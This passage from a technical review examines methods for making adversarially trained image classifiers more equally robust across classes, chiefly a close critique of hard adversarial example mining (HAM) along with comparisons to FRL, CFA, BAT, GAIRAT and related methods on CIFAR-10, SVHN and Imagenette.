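On CIFAR-100, ABSLD raised the average accuracy of the weakest tenth of classes from 3.7% with RSLAD to 5.6%, while the overall average fell from 26.5% to 25.4%.

ABSLD also treats images of the same class differently, although it has only one temperature per class for attacked images. The teacher assigns a higher probability of dog to a cat that looks like a dog than to an unmistakable cat, and the temperature sharpens or softens that difference.

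### Extra labels and extra images

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, add information to the label instead of softening it. Their network has outputs for the transformations applied to an image as well as for the ordinary classes. The label puts 97% of its weight on the class and 3% on the transformation. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for ten epochs, with and without the extra labels, and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255.

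The extra labels cut average robust error from 70.3% to 32.7%, but the standard deviation across classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points. The 5.73% reduction in class imbalance that the abstract reports applies to clean images. The robust error should be checked with AutoAttack, because it is only 6.0 points above the clean error of 26.7%. PGD may raise the loss by changing the transformation outputs without changing the predicted class, in which case it would overstate the network's robustness.

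Another way around the limits of reweighting is to create new images of weak classes, which give the network more to learn from than heavier weights on old images do. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for distillation without access to the teacher's training data. It generates artificial images, with more for the classes on which the teacher has the smallest margins under attack. It raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by 6.4 points compared with earlier methods of this kind. FERD also changes the features of the generated images and spreads the attacks more evenly over the wrong classes, so the extra images may account for only part of the gain.

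## The argument that unfairness arises from easy examples

Most of the methods so far adjust training class by class. In *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, Chenhao Lin and colleagues argue that unequal robustness comes from individual images instead. They call an adversarial example easy if the network still classifies it correctly after the first few steps of the training attack (three of ten on CIFAR-10), and hard otherwise.

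According to this argument, easy examples add nothing to the class errors in FRL's constraints, so training on them cannot make the classes more equal. Their gradients also conflict with those of hard examples, and a class weight cannot resolve a conflict within a class. Discarding the easy examples should therefore improve both fairness and average robustness.

The 2023 preprint attributes unfairness to "over-confident" examples, pictures on which the network is more confident after the attack than before it. The 2025 journal version attributes it to easy examples instead, but reuses some of the preprint's measurements even though the two groups of pictures are not the same.

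### Easy examples and class errors

If the network classifies a picture correctly both before and after the attack, the picture counts towards neither the clean error nor the boundary error of its class. The claim about FRL's constraints is therefore nearly true of counted errors. The exceptions are pictures that the network still classifies correctly after three steps of the attack but misclassifies later. According to the preprint, 53.6% of the training pictures are easy, and about a quarter of those still classified correctly after three steps are misclassified by the end of the attack. Roughly 13% of the training pictures are therefore easy by definition but still count as robust errors.

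Training on easy examples may still help. Xu and colleagues measure the errors in FRL's constraints on held-out pictures, so no training picture, easy or hard, counts towards them. Training on a picture affects these erronly by changing the network's answers on other pictures, and training on a cat that the network already classifies correctly can still help it recognize other cats.

FRL also trains on losses, not counted errors. If the network gives an attacked picture of a cat a probability of 0.55 for cat, its answer is correct, but the cross-entropy loss is still 0.60. Suppose there are only two classes and the network gives the clean picture a probability of 0.90 for cat. FRL's loss on the clean picture is then 0.11, and its Kullback-Leibler term is 0.29. Training reduces both by widening the margin between cat and the other class, which makes the picture harder to attack.

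The rest of the argument depends on these losses, because an example with no loss has no gradient and so could not conflict with any other example. Easy examples can interfere with hard ones only because they add to the loss, even though most of them do not add to the error count.

### Classes with more easy examples

Lin and colleagues plot the share of easy examples in each CIFAR-10 class next to the class's robust accuracy. Airplanes and automobiles rank highest on both measures, and cats and deer rank lowest. They conclude that adversarial training prioritises classes with many easy examples and neglects the others.

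Under the paper's definition, however, the two quantities are almost the same thing. If eₖ is the share of pictures in class k that survive the first three steps, and aₖ the share that survive the whole attack, then

$$e_k=a_k+s_k$$

where sₖ is the share that survive three steps but fail later. (This ignores the few pictures that an attack pushes across the boundary and back again.) A class with high robust accuracy must therefore have many easy examples, and the correlation gives no evidence about which causes which.

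The equation also means that the easy share can hardly be smaller than the robust accuracy, but the chart shows easy shares of about 0.05 to 0.25 and robust accuracies of about 0.2 to 0.7. Measuring the easy shares on training images would not explain this mismatch, because networks are usually more robust on training images than on test images. The easy shares are also far below the overall figure of 53.6%.

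The chart probably shows over-confident examples. The preprint has a similar chart under that name, with shares of 4.1% for cats, 3.3% for deer, 27.7% for airplanes and 23.3% for automobiles. A related chart in the journal version's appendix has an axis labelled "over-confident" and a caption about easy examples.

The change matters because over-confident examples are unlikely to dominate training. In cross-entropy training, the gradient on the true class's output score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. The paper's main plot of over-confident examples covers confidences from 97% to 100%. If these are confidences in the true class, the gradient is at most 0.03, compared with 0.80 for a hard example with a probability of 0.20. Easy examples with a probability near 0.55 have a much larger gradient, about 0.45, but the plot does not appear to show them separately.

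### The gradient conflict

To test for conflict, Lin and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of each easy example and each hard example. The average was −0.1105. A negative value means that a small training step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on the other.

This average covers pairs from all classes, but the objection to class weights concerns conflict within a class. If the classes are the same size, fewer than one pair in ten has both examples in the same class, because easy examples are concentrated in the robust classes and hard ones in the weak classes.

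Pairs from different classes tend to conflict whether they are easy or hard. If we look only at the gradients on the network's ten output scores, and assume that the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over the nine wrong classes, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two pictures from different classes is exactly −1/9, or about −0.111, however confident the network is about either. For two pictures from the same class, the similarity between these gradients is always positive, because both push the same score up and the other nine down. Same-class pairs would raise the overall average, so this simple case does not reproduce the measured value. It does show that a negative average is not evidence of conflict within a class.

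Such a conflict can still arise deeper in the network. Suppose one cat's score for cat is 2 higher than its score for dog, while another cat's is 1 lower. If a change in the weights doubles all the scores, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02 on the first cat and rises from 1.31 to 2.13 on the second. Training on easy examples therefore pushes the network to be more confident, while training on misclassified ones pushes it to be less confident. Discarding the easy examples would resolve this conflict by making the network less confident, but that would not necessarily make cats more robust. Lower confidence could also make PGD a less reliable test, as it was for hypersphere embedding.

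Some conflict between gradients is unavoidable late in training. Once the average loss stops falling, the gradients of all the examples add up to roughly zero, so the total gradient of any group, even one chosen at random, points opposite to that of the rest. To show that the distinction between easy and hard examples matters, the measurement would need to compare pairs within each class and include pairs of two easy or two hard examples. As it stands, it makes a conflict plausible but does not show that class weights fail because of one.

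### Robust overfitting and the value of easy examples

The strongest evidence for the argument is an experiment in which Lin and colleagues discarded easy examples during training. After 120 epochs, robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 50.53%, compared with 43.50% for ordinary adversarial training. They attribute the gain to a reduction in robust overfitting.

They define robust overfitting unusually, as the network being more confident on an adversarial example than on the corresponding clean picture. This is a property of one picture at one moment in training. The standard meaning, from Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), is a fall in robust accuracy on test data late in training. A network could be over-confident on many adversarial examples without any such fall. The 7-point gain is in test accuracy, so it is evidence only about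 overfitting in the standard sense.

Early stopping can produce a gain of similar size. When Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, its robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Using the earlier checkpoint therefore improved robust accuracy by 8.2 points. The networks differ, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but Lin and colleagues' figures do not show that discarding easy examples works better than stopping early.

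Other researchers have found a similar benefit from removing examples with low loss. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 while leaving out examples in particular ranges of loss. Leaving out low-loss examples eliminated robust overfitting, but leaving out high-loss ones did not. They proposed increasing the loss on the low-loss examples rather than discarding them, because robust training needs a lot of data.

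Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack over all of training. A network trained on only the 10,000 easiest images showed no robust overfitting, while one trained on only the 10,000 hardest overfitted severely. When they trained on all the images, the loss on the hardest ones fell fastest late in training, just as robust error on test data was rising.

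The two findings are compatible because the groups define difficulty differently. Yu and colleagues use an example's current loss, and found that the overfitting came mainly from examples whose loss had become low after the learning rate was cut. Liu and colleagues use its average loss over all epochs. A picture that the network misclassifies for 100 epochs and then memorises is hard by their measure, but has a low loss by the end of training. So both groups may be blaming many of the same pictures.

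This also better explains why discarding easy examples helps. Lin and colleagues reclassify the examples in every batch, so they discard a memorised picture for as long as it survives the three-step attack, and the network stops fitting it more closely. The benefit would come from limiting memorisation, not from resolving a conflict between two fixed groups of pictures.

Memorising hard pictures can be especially harmful when their labels are doubtful. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to hard examples whose labels are too noisy for adversarial training. It also found that largely the same pictures were hard for two different networks, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the networks' losses under attack on 500 pictures.

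Pictures that are easy throughout training still have some use, though. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) permanently removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and measured average test accuracy.

| Pictures removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
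| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the easiest pictures lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points. At least for average robustness, this contradicts the claim in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* that easy examples are useless or even harmful. The result is weaker evidence against discarding easy examples batch by batch, because a picture discarded in one epoch can return in the next if the network starts to get it wrong. These averages also don't measure fairness. The hardest pictures probably include many cats and deer, so removing them could lower robust accuracy on the weakest classes even as the average improves.

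### Dropping confident examples and dropping at random

Lin and colleagues tested the link to fairness directly by dropping 10, 20 or 30% of the training examples according to confidence. In a separate experiment, they dropped examples at random. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for both experiments.

| Share dropped | Worst-class clean error, dropped by confidence | Worst-class clean error, dropped at random | Worst-class robust error, dropped by confidence | Worst-class robust error, dropped at random |
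|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 33.0 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| 10% | 31.6 | 34.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 33.0 | 32.2 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| 30% | 30.4 | 33.5 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| 40% | – | 33.4 | – | 83.5 |

Worst-class robust error averages 84.3% with either method over the three drop rates that the experiments share. Dropping by confidence does better at 10%, and random dropping does better at 20% and 30%. The sampling error of a single score is about 1.1 points, so the 3.0-point improvement at 10% might be real. But it almost disappears when more of the confident examples are dropped, which would be surprising if those examples were causing the unfairness.

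Worst-class clean error supports the argument slightly more. It averages 31.7% when examples are dropped by confidence and 33.3% when they are dropped at random, but it does not fall steadily as the share of dropped examples grows.

Although these results are similar, the journal version concludes that dropping easy examples improves both clean and robust fairness, while random dropping does not improve fairness. The preprint's conclusion from the same confidence experiment is more cautious and fits the figures better. It says that dropping over-confident examples does not necessarily harm fairness much and could improve it.

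The small effect is unsurprising if the dropped examples were the ones with the highest confidence, since their gradients were already close to zero. Discarding every example that survives three attack steps is a much larger change because it removes about half of the training pictures, including many that the network only just gets right. Discarding easy examples raised average accuracy by 7 points, but that average does not show whether cats and deer benefited. A direct test of the argument would train one network without these examples and without reweighting the rest, train a second with the same number removed at random from each class, and compare their worst-class robust error at both the best and the last checkpoint.

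## Hard adversarial example mining compared with class-wise methods

HAM, the training method in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, discards the easy adversarial examples in each batch and weights the hard ones by how abruptly the network's output changes under attack. It uses no class weights, class budgets or fairness penalty. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Imagenette, HAM has lower worst-class robust error than PGD training, FRL, BAT, Fairly Adversarial Training and CFA.

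### How HAM chooses and weights examples

HAM trains on every example for the first 50 epochs. From then on, it handles each batch as follows:

1. Attack every picture with M steps of PGD.
2. Discard the pictures that the network still classifies correctly.
3. Continue the attack on the remaining pictures until it reaches K steps.
4. Give each remaining picture a weight and update the network on the weighted loss.

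K is 10. M is 3 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and 5 on SVHN. Each step changes a colour value by up to 2/255, so three steps can change it by at most 6/255, three quarters of the budget. A CIFAR-10 image can therefore count as easy without being tested against a full-strength attack. On SVHN, five steps can use the full budget.

The weight of a hard picture depends on the network's raw output scores s, one per class. If xʲ is the picture after j attack steps, then

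$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}(z+\lambda),\qquad z=\max_j\big\|s(x^{j+1})-s(x^{j})\big\|_1,\qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here z is the largest total change in the scores during a single step, and λ is a constant.

If the network misclassifies two cat pictures after three steps, the difference between their weights depends on λ. Suppose that in the first picture's largest step, the score for cat falls by 1.2, the score for dog rises by 1.0, and the other eight scores change by 0.3 in total, so z is 2.5. In the second picture's largest step, the corresponding changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so z is 0.6. With λ = 0, the weights are 0.92 and 0.65. With λ = −3, they are 0.38 and 0.08, so the first picture counts 4.5 times as much as the second. With λ = 3, both weights are close to 1, so the weighting has almost no effect. Neither the journal version nor the 2023 preprint gives the value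 of λ, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributes.

Lin and colleagues avoid weighting by loss because a picture with a high loss already influences training heavily, and extra weight could make the network overfit it. Their measure instead gives a high weight to a picture that the network classifies confidently and then gets wrong within three steps. If the score for cat starts m above the score for dog, and the network predicts dog after M steps, at least one of those steps must have narrowed the gap by at least m/M, so z is at least m/M. A picture that the network misclassifies even without an attack may have a low weight, because its scores need not change much.

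HAM's objective is a plain sum of weighted losses. If the code divides that sum by the full batch size, discarding half the images also makes each update smaller, as a lower learning rate would. That could affect robust overfitting regardless of which images HAM discards.

### The class weights implicit in HAM

Although HAM ignores class labels when it sets its weights, it changes how much each class counts. If eₖ is the share of easy examples in class k, and w̄ₖ is the average weight of its hard examples, the class has a total weight proportional to

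$$(1-e_k)\,\bar w_k$$

The PGD-trained network from Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its robust error is 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for automobiles. If HAM kept pictures from each class in proportion to its robust error, cats would make up 15.0% of the remaining training data and automobiles 6.2%, compared with 10% each before. A class-wise method would get the same balance by giving cats a weight of 1.50 and automobiles 0.62.

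HAM updates this balance in every batch, as FAAL does, and the implicit weights move closer together as the classes become more equal. Unlike FAAL, HAM also distinguishes between images of the same class. Its results combine both effects, so a better score than a class-wise method does not show that treating those images differently caused the improvement.

### Results on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Imagenette

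Lin and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet18 for 120 epochs, reducing the learning rate after epochs 60, 90 and 110. They used ten-step PGD for training and PGD-20 for testing, both at 8/255, and ran the fairness methods with their original settings. The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is the robust error of the best class, calculated as the worst-class error minus the maximum class discrepancy.

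| Dataset and method | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class | Maximum class discrepancy | Robust error, best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PGD training | 56.6 | 85.5 | 51.2 | 34.3 |
| FRL | 56.4 | 80.1 | 44.3 | 35.8 |
| BAT | 49.8 | 75.9 | 50.8 | 25.1 |
| Fairly Adversarial Training | 56.4 | 83.9 | 51.1 | 32.8 |
| CFA | 44.1 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| HAM | 48.1 | 64.2 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
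| **SVHN** | | | | |
| PGD training | 49.1 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| FRL | 49.6 | 64.3 | 33.6 | 30.6 |
| BAT | 34.3 | 57.4 | 46.1 | 11.3 |
| Fairly Adversarial Training | 58.3 | 75.6 | 29.3 | 46.3 |
| CFA | 44.7 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 23.4 |
| HAM | 38.3 | 47.0 | 32.9 | 14.1 |
| **Imagenette** | | | | |
| PGD training | 64.5 | 79.2 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| FRL | 66.4 | 78.8 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| BAT | 63.9 | 88.1 | 51.7 | 36.4 |
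| Fairly Adversarial Training | 63.4 | 80.1 | 38.3 | 41.8 |
| CFA | 66.3 | 84.5 | 29.3 | 55.2 |
| HAM | 61.0 | 73.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

On CIFAR-10, HAM lowers PGD training's worst-class error by 21.3 points and its best-class error by 1.0 point, so it does not level down. HAM's worst-class error is only 2.2 points lower than CFA's, and its average error is 4 points higher. The gap between HAM's best and worst classes is 14.0 points narrower than CFA's, but 11.8 of those points come from HAM's higher best-class error. Average error on the nine classes other than the weakest is 46.3% with HAM and 41.6% with CFA. A user who cares only about the weakest class might still choose HAM, but CFA protects more images overall.

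HAM's advantage is much clearer on SVHN. Its worst-class error is 13.7 points lower than CFA's, and its best-class error is 9.3 points lower. Compared with PGD training, HAM improves the worst class by 18.9 points and the best by 20.0, so its maximum class discrepancy is slightly larger. Fairly Adversarial Training has the smallest discrepancy on this dataset because its best-class error is so high, and its worst-class error is also the highest of any method.

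CFA has the smallest discrepancy on Imagenette for the same reason. HAM beats it by 11.5 points on the worst class and 19.0 on the best. CFA also does worse than PGD training on average and on the worst class, possibly because of its settings. With PGD training, the worst Imagenette class reaches only 20.8% robust accuracy, so CFA's 20% threshold for including an epoch in its weight average could exclude many epochs.

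### Clean and boundary errors

FRL looks weaker in the journal version than in the preprint, which tested four versions of it. The CIFAR-10 row in the journal matches Reweight with 7-point thresholds, although the combination of Reweight and Remargin did much better. The preprint also separates clean error from boundary error. Its figures for CIFAR-10, again in per cent, include the following:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Boundary, average | Boundary, worst class | Robust, worst class |
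|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 15.4 | 33.0 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 85.5 |
| FRL, Reweight, 7-point thresholds | 16.6 | 30.9 | 39.8 | 53.8 | 80.1 |
| FRL, both, 5-point thresholds | 19.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 72.8 |
| BAT | 13.2 | 25.8 | 36.6 | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| Fairly Adversarial Training | 15.3 | 31.5 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 83.9 |
| HAM | 17.1 | 28.9 | 31.0 | 35.3 | 64.2 |

On the worst class, HAM leads the best version of FRL by 8.6 points, rather than the 15.9 reported in the journal. Comparing HAM with the best version of FRL also reduces its lead on Imagenette from 5.7 points to 3.4, but on SVHN the lead is still 14.9 points.

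HAM's improvement comes mostly from lower boundary error. Compared with PGD training, it lowers the worst boundary error by 22.6 points and the worst clean error by 4.1, while average clean error rises by 1.7. In contrast, FRL's Reweight variant did little to reduce boundary error in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

HAM's highest per-class clean and boundary errors add up to exactly its highest per-class robust error, so one class must have the highest error of each kind. With PGD training they add up to 90.9%, above the highest robust error of 85.5%, so the highest clean and boundary errors belong to different classes. In Xu and colleagues' network, those classes were cats and deer. HAM appears to have lowered the boundary error for deer enough that the class with the highest clean error, probably cats, also has the highest boundary error.

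### CIFAR-100 and the reported spreads

On CIFAR-100, no method protects the weakest class. Lin and colleagues report a worst-class error of 99% for HAM and Fairly Adversarial Training and 100% for the other four, a difference of one test image. HAM has the lowest average error, at 77.0%, compared with 77.1% for BAT and 79.4% for PGD training. It also has the largest discrepancy, 75 points, because its best class has an error of 24%. HAM's results come from a modified version that puts some weight on clean examples, since discarding easy examples leaves little to learn from when each class has only 500 training images.

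Average accuracy over the weakest tenth of classes would be more informative than accuracy on the single worst class, which cannot reliably show differences of the size that Zhao and colleagues found between CFA and DAFA. On CIFAR-100, they found that this average was 7.0% for CFA and 5.1% for DAFA under PGD, and 3.2% and 2.3% under AutoAttack.

The spreads reported with the journal's results are also unreliable. For all five fairness methods, the three spreads on CIFAR-100 are identical to those on Imagenette, evidently because of a copying error. One entry gives FRL's worst-class error as 100% ± 0.43, but no run can exceed 100%, so an average of exactly 100% would require every run to have the same error.

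The CIFAR-10 figures may each come from a single run. The journal version describes its results as averages of three runs, but its average and worst-class errors match the preprint's to two decimals for every method tested in both. All the worst-class errors are also multiples of 0.1%, as they must be for a single run on a class's 1,000 test images. An average of three runs would be such a multiple only about a third of the time.

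HAM's worst-class score has a sampling error of 1.5 points for a single run, not counting variation between training runs. Its 2.2-point lead over CFA on CIFAR-10 could therefore be due to chance, but its 10.4-point lead over BAT on SVHN is almost certainly too large for that.

### Training time and combinations with other methods

Lin and colleagues also combined HAM with two methods designed for average robustness. The first, MART, puts more weight on pictures whose unattacked versions the network is unsure about. The second is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Zhang and colleagues combined with FAAL. The table also includes Fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. All results are for CIFAR-10.

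| Method | Boundary error, worst class (%) | Robust error, worst class (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 57.9 | 85.5 | 142 |
| HAM | 35.3 | 64.2 | 78 |
| MART | 49.5 | 75.5 | 131 |
| MART, HAM | 21.9 | 51.0 | 99 |
| AWP | 38.2 | 75.3 | 203 |
| AWP, HAM | 21.1 | 50.6 | 146 |
| BAT | 53.2 | 75.9 | 498 |
| Fast adversarial training | 48.7 | 86.3 | 16 |

HAM saves time because it stops attacking easy pictures after three steps and then leaves them out of the weight update. PGD training needs eleven passes forward and backward through the network for each picture, ten for the attack and one for the update. If 53.6% of the pictures are easy, as in the preprint, HAM needs

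$$3+0.464\times 8\approx 6.7$$

passes per picture on average. That would take about 87 seconds per epoch, not far from the measured 78. The scores that determine the weights come from the attack itself, so they add almost no cost.

The reported 45% reduction in overall training time does not follow from these measurements, because HAM trains on every picture for the first 50 epochs. Fifty epochs at 142 seconds and seventy at 78 take 3.5 hours, which is 26% less than the 4.7 hours for PGD training. The 78 seconds cannot be an average over all 120 epochs, because the last 70 would then take 32 seconds each, and three attack steps on every picture alone take about 39 seconds.

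BAT is an unusually slow baseline, because Zhang and colleagues found that FAAL, FRL, CFA and WAT take little longer per epoch than TRADES. HAM should still be faster per epoch than any of them when training from scratch. If a network has already had adversarial training, fine-tuning it with FAAL for two epochs takes much less computation than training from scratch with HAM.

### What the ablations show

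On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Lin and colleagues varied M, the number of attack steps before HAM discards images, from 1 to 7. Small values hurt fairness, but the harm mostly disappeared at M = 3 and above. After only one or two steps, the model still classifies most images correctly, so HAM discards most of the training data, including many images that the model would have misclassified after a slightly longer attack. Larger values of M keep more images but save less time.

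HAM worked best when it started between epochs 40 and 60, shortly before or at the first cut in the learning rate. When it ran from the beginning, training fluctuated and had difficulty converging. Easy examples therefore seem necessary early in training, even if they can be dropped later.

In another test, "inverse HAM" discarded the hard examples and trained on the easy ones.

| Method | Robust error, average (%) | Robust error, worst class (%) |
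|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.6 | 85.5 |
| Inverse HAM | 52.9 | 83.9 |
| HAM | 48.1 | 64.2 |

The 19.7-point gap between HAM and inverse HAM on the worst class is good evidence that hard examples matter for weak classes. Lin and colleagues also take the result as support for discarding easy examples, but inverse HAM beats PGD training on both measures. If easy examples were useless or harmful, training on them alone should do worse than training on all examples.

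The worst-class result is especially surprising. By the same rough calculation as before, inverse HAM would keep only 17% of the cats but 66% of the automobiles, yet the worst class does slightly better than with PGD training. Something other than the choice of examples must be giving both versions of HAM an advantage over PGD training.

### The baseline's checkpoint

Robust overfitting in the baseline is a likely reason. Lin and colleagues report an average robust error of 56.62% for PGD training in the main comparison and 56.50% elsewhere after all 120 epochs, so the main comparison seems to use the last checkpoint. Discarding about half of the images late in training could reduce overfitting regardless of which half is discarded. Liu and colleagues found no robust overfitting when they trained a network only on the easiest CIFAR-10 images, which fits the result for inverse HAM.

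The choice of checkpoint cannot explain all of HAM's improvement. In Wei and colleagues' PGD training, the best checkpoint had 3.7 points higher average robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the last, and 4.6 points higher worst-class accuracy. If Lin and colleagues' baseline lost a similar amount between its best and last checkpoints, early stopping would account for nearly half of HAM's 8.6-point gain in average accuracy, but only about a fifth of its 21.3-point gain in worst-class accuracy.

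The effect on the fairness baselines could also be large. CFA, whose weight averaging guards against overfitting, is the only one that comes close to HAM on CIFAR-10. FRL does much better in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who also used a PreAct-ResNet18 and PGD-20 but reported FRL's best results over 80 epochs of fine-tuning. The table gives accuracies in per cent after fine-tuning a PGD-trained network.

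| Fine-tuning method | PGD-20, average | PGD-20, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 16.8 | 47.4 | 12.9 |
| FRL, both, 5-point thresholds | 48.2 | 34.2 | 44.5 | 30.7 |
| FRL, both, 7-point thresholds | 49.1 | 35.2 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| FAAL | 50.0 | 34.8 | 45.5 | 31.1 |
| FAAL with AWP | 51.6 | 38.7 | 46.7 | 30.1 |
| FAAL with TRADES and AWP | 50.0 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 30.2 |

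Under PGD-20, HAM's errors correspond to a worst-class accuracy of 35.8% and an average of 52.0%. FRL nearly matches HAM on the weakest class, though its average is about 3 to 4 points lower. We can't rank the two methods from these figures, because HAM's seem to come from its last checkpoint and FRL's from its best. But they do show that FRL can achieve a higher worst-class accuracy than the 27.2% its best version reached in Lin and colleagues' tests.

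### The missing AutoAttack results

Neither version of *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* reports AutoAttack results, and HAM does not appear in the later AutoAttack comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues or Zhi and colleagues. AutoAttack can reverse a ranking based on PGD-20. In the last table, worst-class accuracy falls by 3.5 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack for FRL with 5-point thresholds, but by 10.1 for FAAL with TRADES and AWP. That version of FAAL leads FRL by 6.1 points under PGD-20 and trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. HAM's lead over CFA is much smaller than this 6.6-point change, so it may not hold under AutoAttack.

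BAT's PGD-20 score on SVHN is even less reliable. BAT has the lowest average error, 34.3%, in Lin and colleagues' SVHN tests. But when Zhi and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 with BAT, its average robust accuracy was 41.6% under a 100-step PGD attack and 24.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.2% and 47.3% for PGD training. Its worst-class accuracy was 15.8%, about half of the 31.9% for PGD training. Comparing methods on SVHN with PGD-20 alone can therefore make a weak method look like the strongest.

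The combination of MART and HAM most needs a stronger test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a larger network, MART's worst-class accuracy was 32.5% under PGD-20 but only 22.0% under AutoAttack. PGD training's fell about half as much, from 29.9% to 24.4%, so it did better than MART on the worst class under AutoAttack.

With HAM, MART and AWP reach worst-class accuracies of 49.0% and 49.4% under PGD-20 on the smaller network. The highest figure for any larger network in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 43.4%, with both FAAL and AWP. Such a large advantage could be real, but PGD could also be overstating the robustness. Other methods that weight individual examples have lost much of their apparent robustness under stronger attacks.

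HAM might make a network look more robust to PGD than it is, in two ways. Discarding confident, correctly classified images can make the network less confident, as the gradient argument implied. HAM also gives the most weight to images whose scores change sharply in one attack step, which could train the network to reduce those changes without moving its decision boundary. PGD would then have a weaker gradient to follow. No published test of HAM shows whether either effect occurs, but AutoAttack would reveal much of any overstated robustness.

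### Stronger class-wise methods and a missing control

Lin and colleagues describe WAT and FAAL in their review of earlier work but do not test them. They also leave out DAFA, which appeared in January 2024. These three methods matter more to the claim about class-wise training than FRL or BAT, because they generally improved accuracy on the weakest class more under strong attacks. Beating FRL and BAT shows that HAM is competitive with some class-wise training, but it does not show that acting on whole classes is the wrong approach.

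HAM also combines discarding easy examples with weighting, and no ablation tests the weights separately. The experiment that discarded easy examples gave an average robust error of 49.5%, compared with 48.1% for full HAM. If that experiment left out the weights, discarding accounts for most of the average gain and weighting adds about 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues do not report the worst-class error for that network, so the weights could matter more for fairness. Dropping images at random barely helped the weakest class, so a smaller training set alone is unlikely to explain HAM's effect on that class.

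An experiment could separate the effects of example weighting and class weighting by computing HAM's weights in each batch and then replacing each picture's weight with the average for its class, counting discarded pictures as zero. All the cats in a batch would then share one weight, which would still differ from the weight for ships. If this version matched HAM under AutoAttack, the improvement would come from HAM's implicit class weights. If HAM did better, the difference would come from distinguishing easy and hard pictures of the same class.

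## Other example-level methods and the evidence against favouring hard examples

HAM is one of several methods that treat training images individually. GAIRAT and Friendly Adversarial Training, both from 2020, were designed to improve average accuracy and robustness, while the more recent FairAT and CAAT were also designed to improve fairness. Their results provide little evidence that favouring hard images helps in general, and research on memorisation suggests that the hardest images should be given less weight.

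### GAIRAT and Friendly Adversarial Training

GAIRAT, introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), gives an image more weight the fewer attack steps it takes to change the network's prediction. Even large networks hardly reach zero error on attacked CIFAR-10 training images within 100 epochs, so the paper argues that training should focus their limited capacity on images near the decision boundary. It also suggests that images far from the boundary, which become more numerous as training goes on, can overwhelm the rest and cause robust overfitting.

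GAIRAT runs a K-step PGD attack on every image and counts the steps κ for which the network's answer stays correct. The weight is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

and GAIRAT divides it by the sum of the weights in the batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weight before this division is 0.998 for an image that gives way after two steps, 0.5 after five and 0.00005 for one that survives all ten. GAIRAT therefore all but discards the survivors, much as HAM does. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 and gets the highest weight. As with HAM, training begins with a period of equal weights, because distances from the boundary mean little before the network has learned where to put it.

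Friendly Adversarial Training weights all examples equally and changes the attack instead. It stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later, much as BAT does. This makes an easily attacked image easier to learn, whereas GAIRAT gives it more weight.

### Partial gains in fairness

Sun and colleagues tested both methods when they introduced BAT. The table gives error rates in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255.

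| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Boundary, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 13.4 | 31.4 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 81.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 12.8 | 27.8 | 57.8 | 51.7 | 79.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.8 | 36.3 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 73.8 |
| Friendly Adversarial Training | 12.5 | 27.8 | 57.7 | 51.5 | 83.2 |
| GAIRAT | 16.7 | 34.9 | 46.9 | 49.2 | 79.3 |

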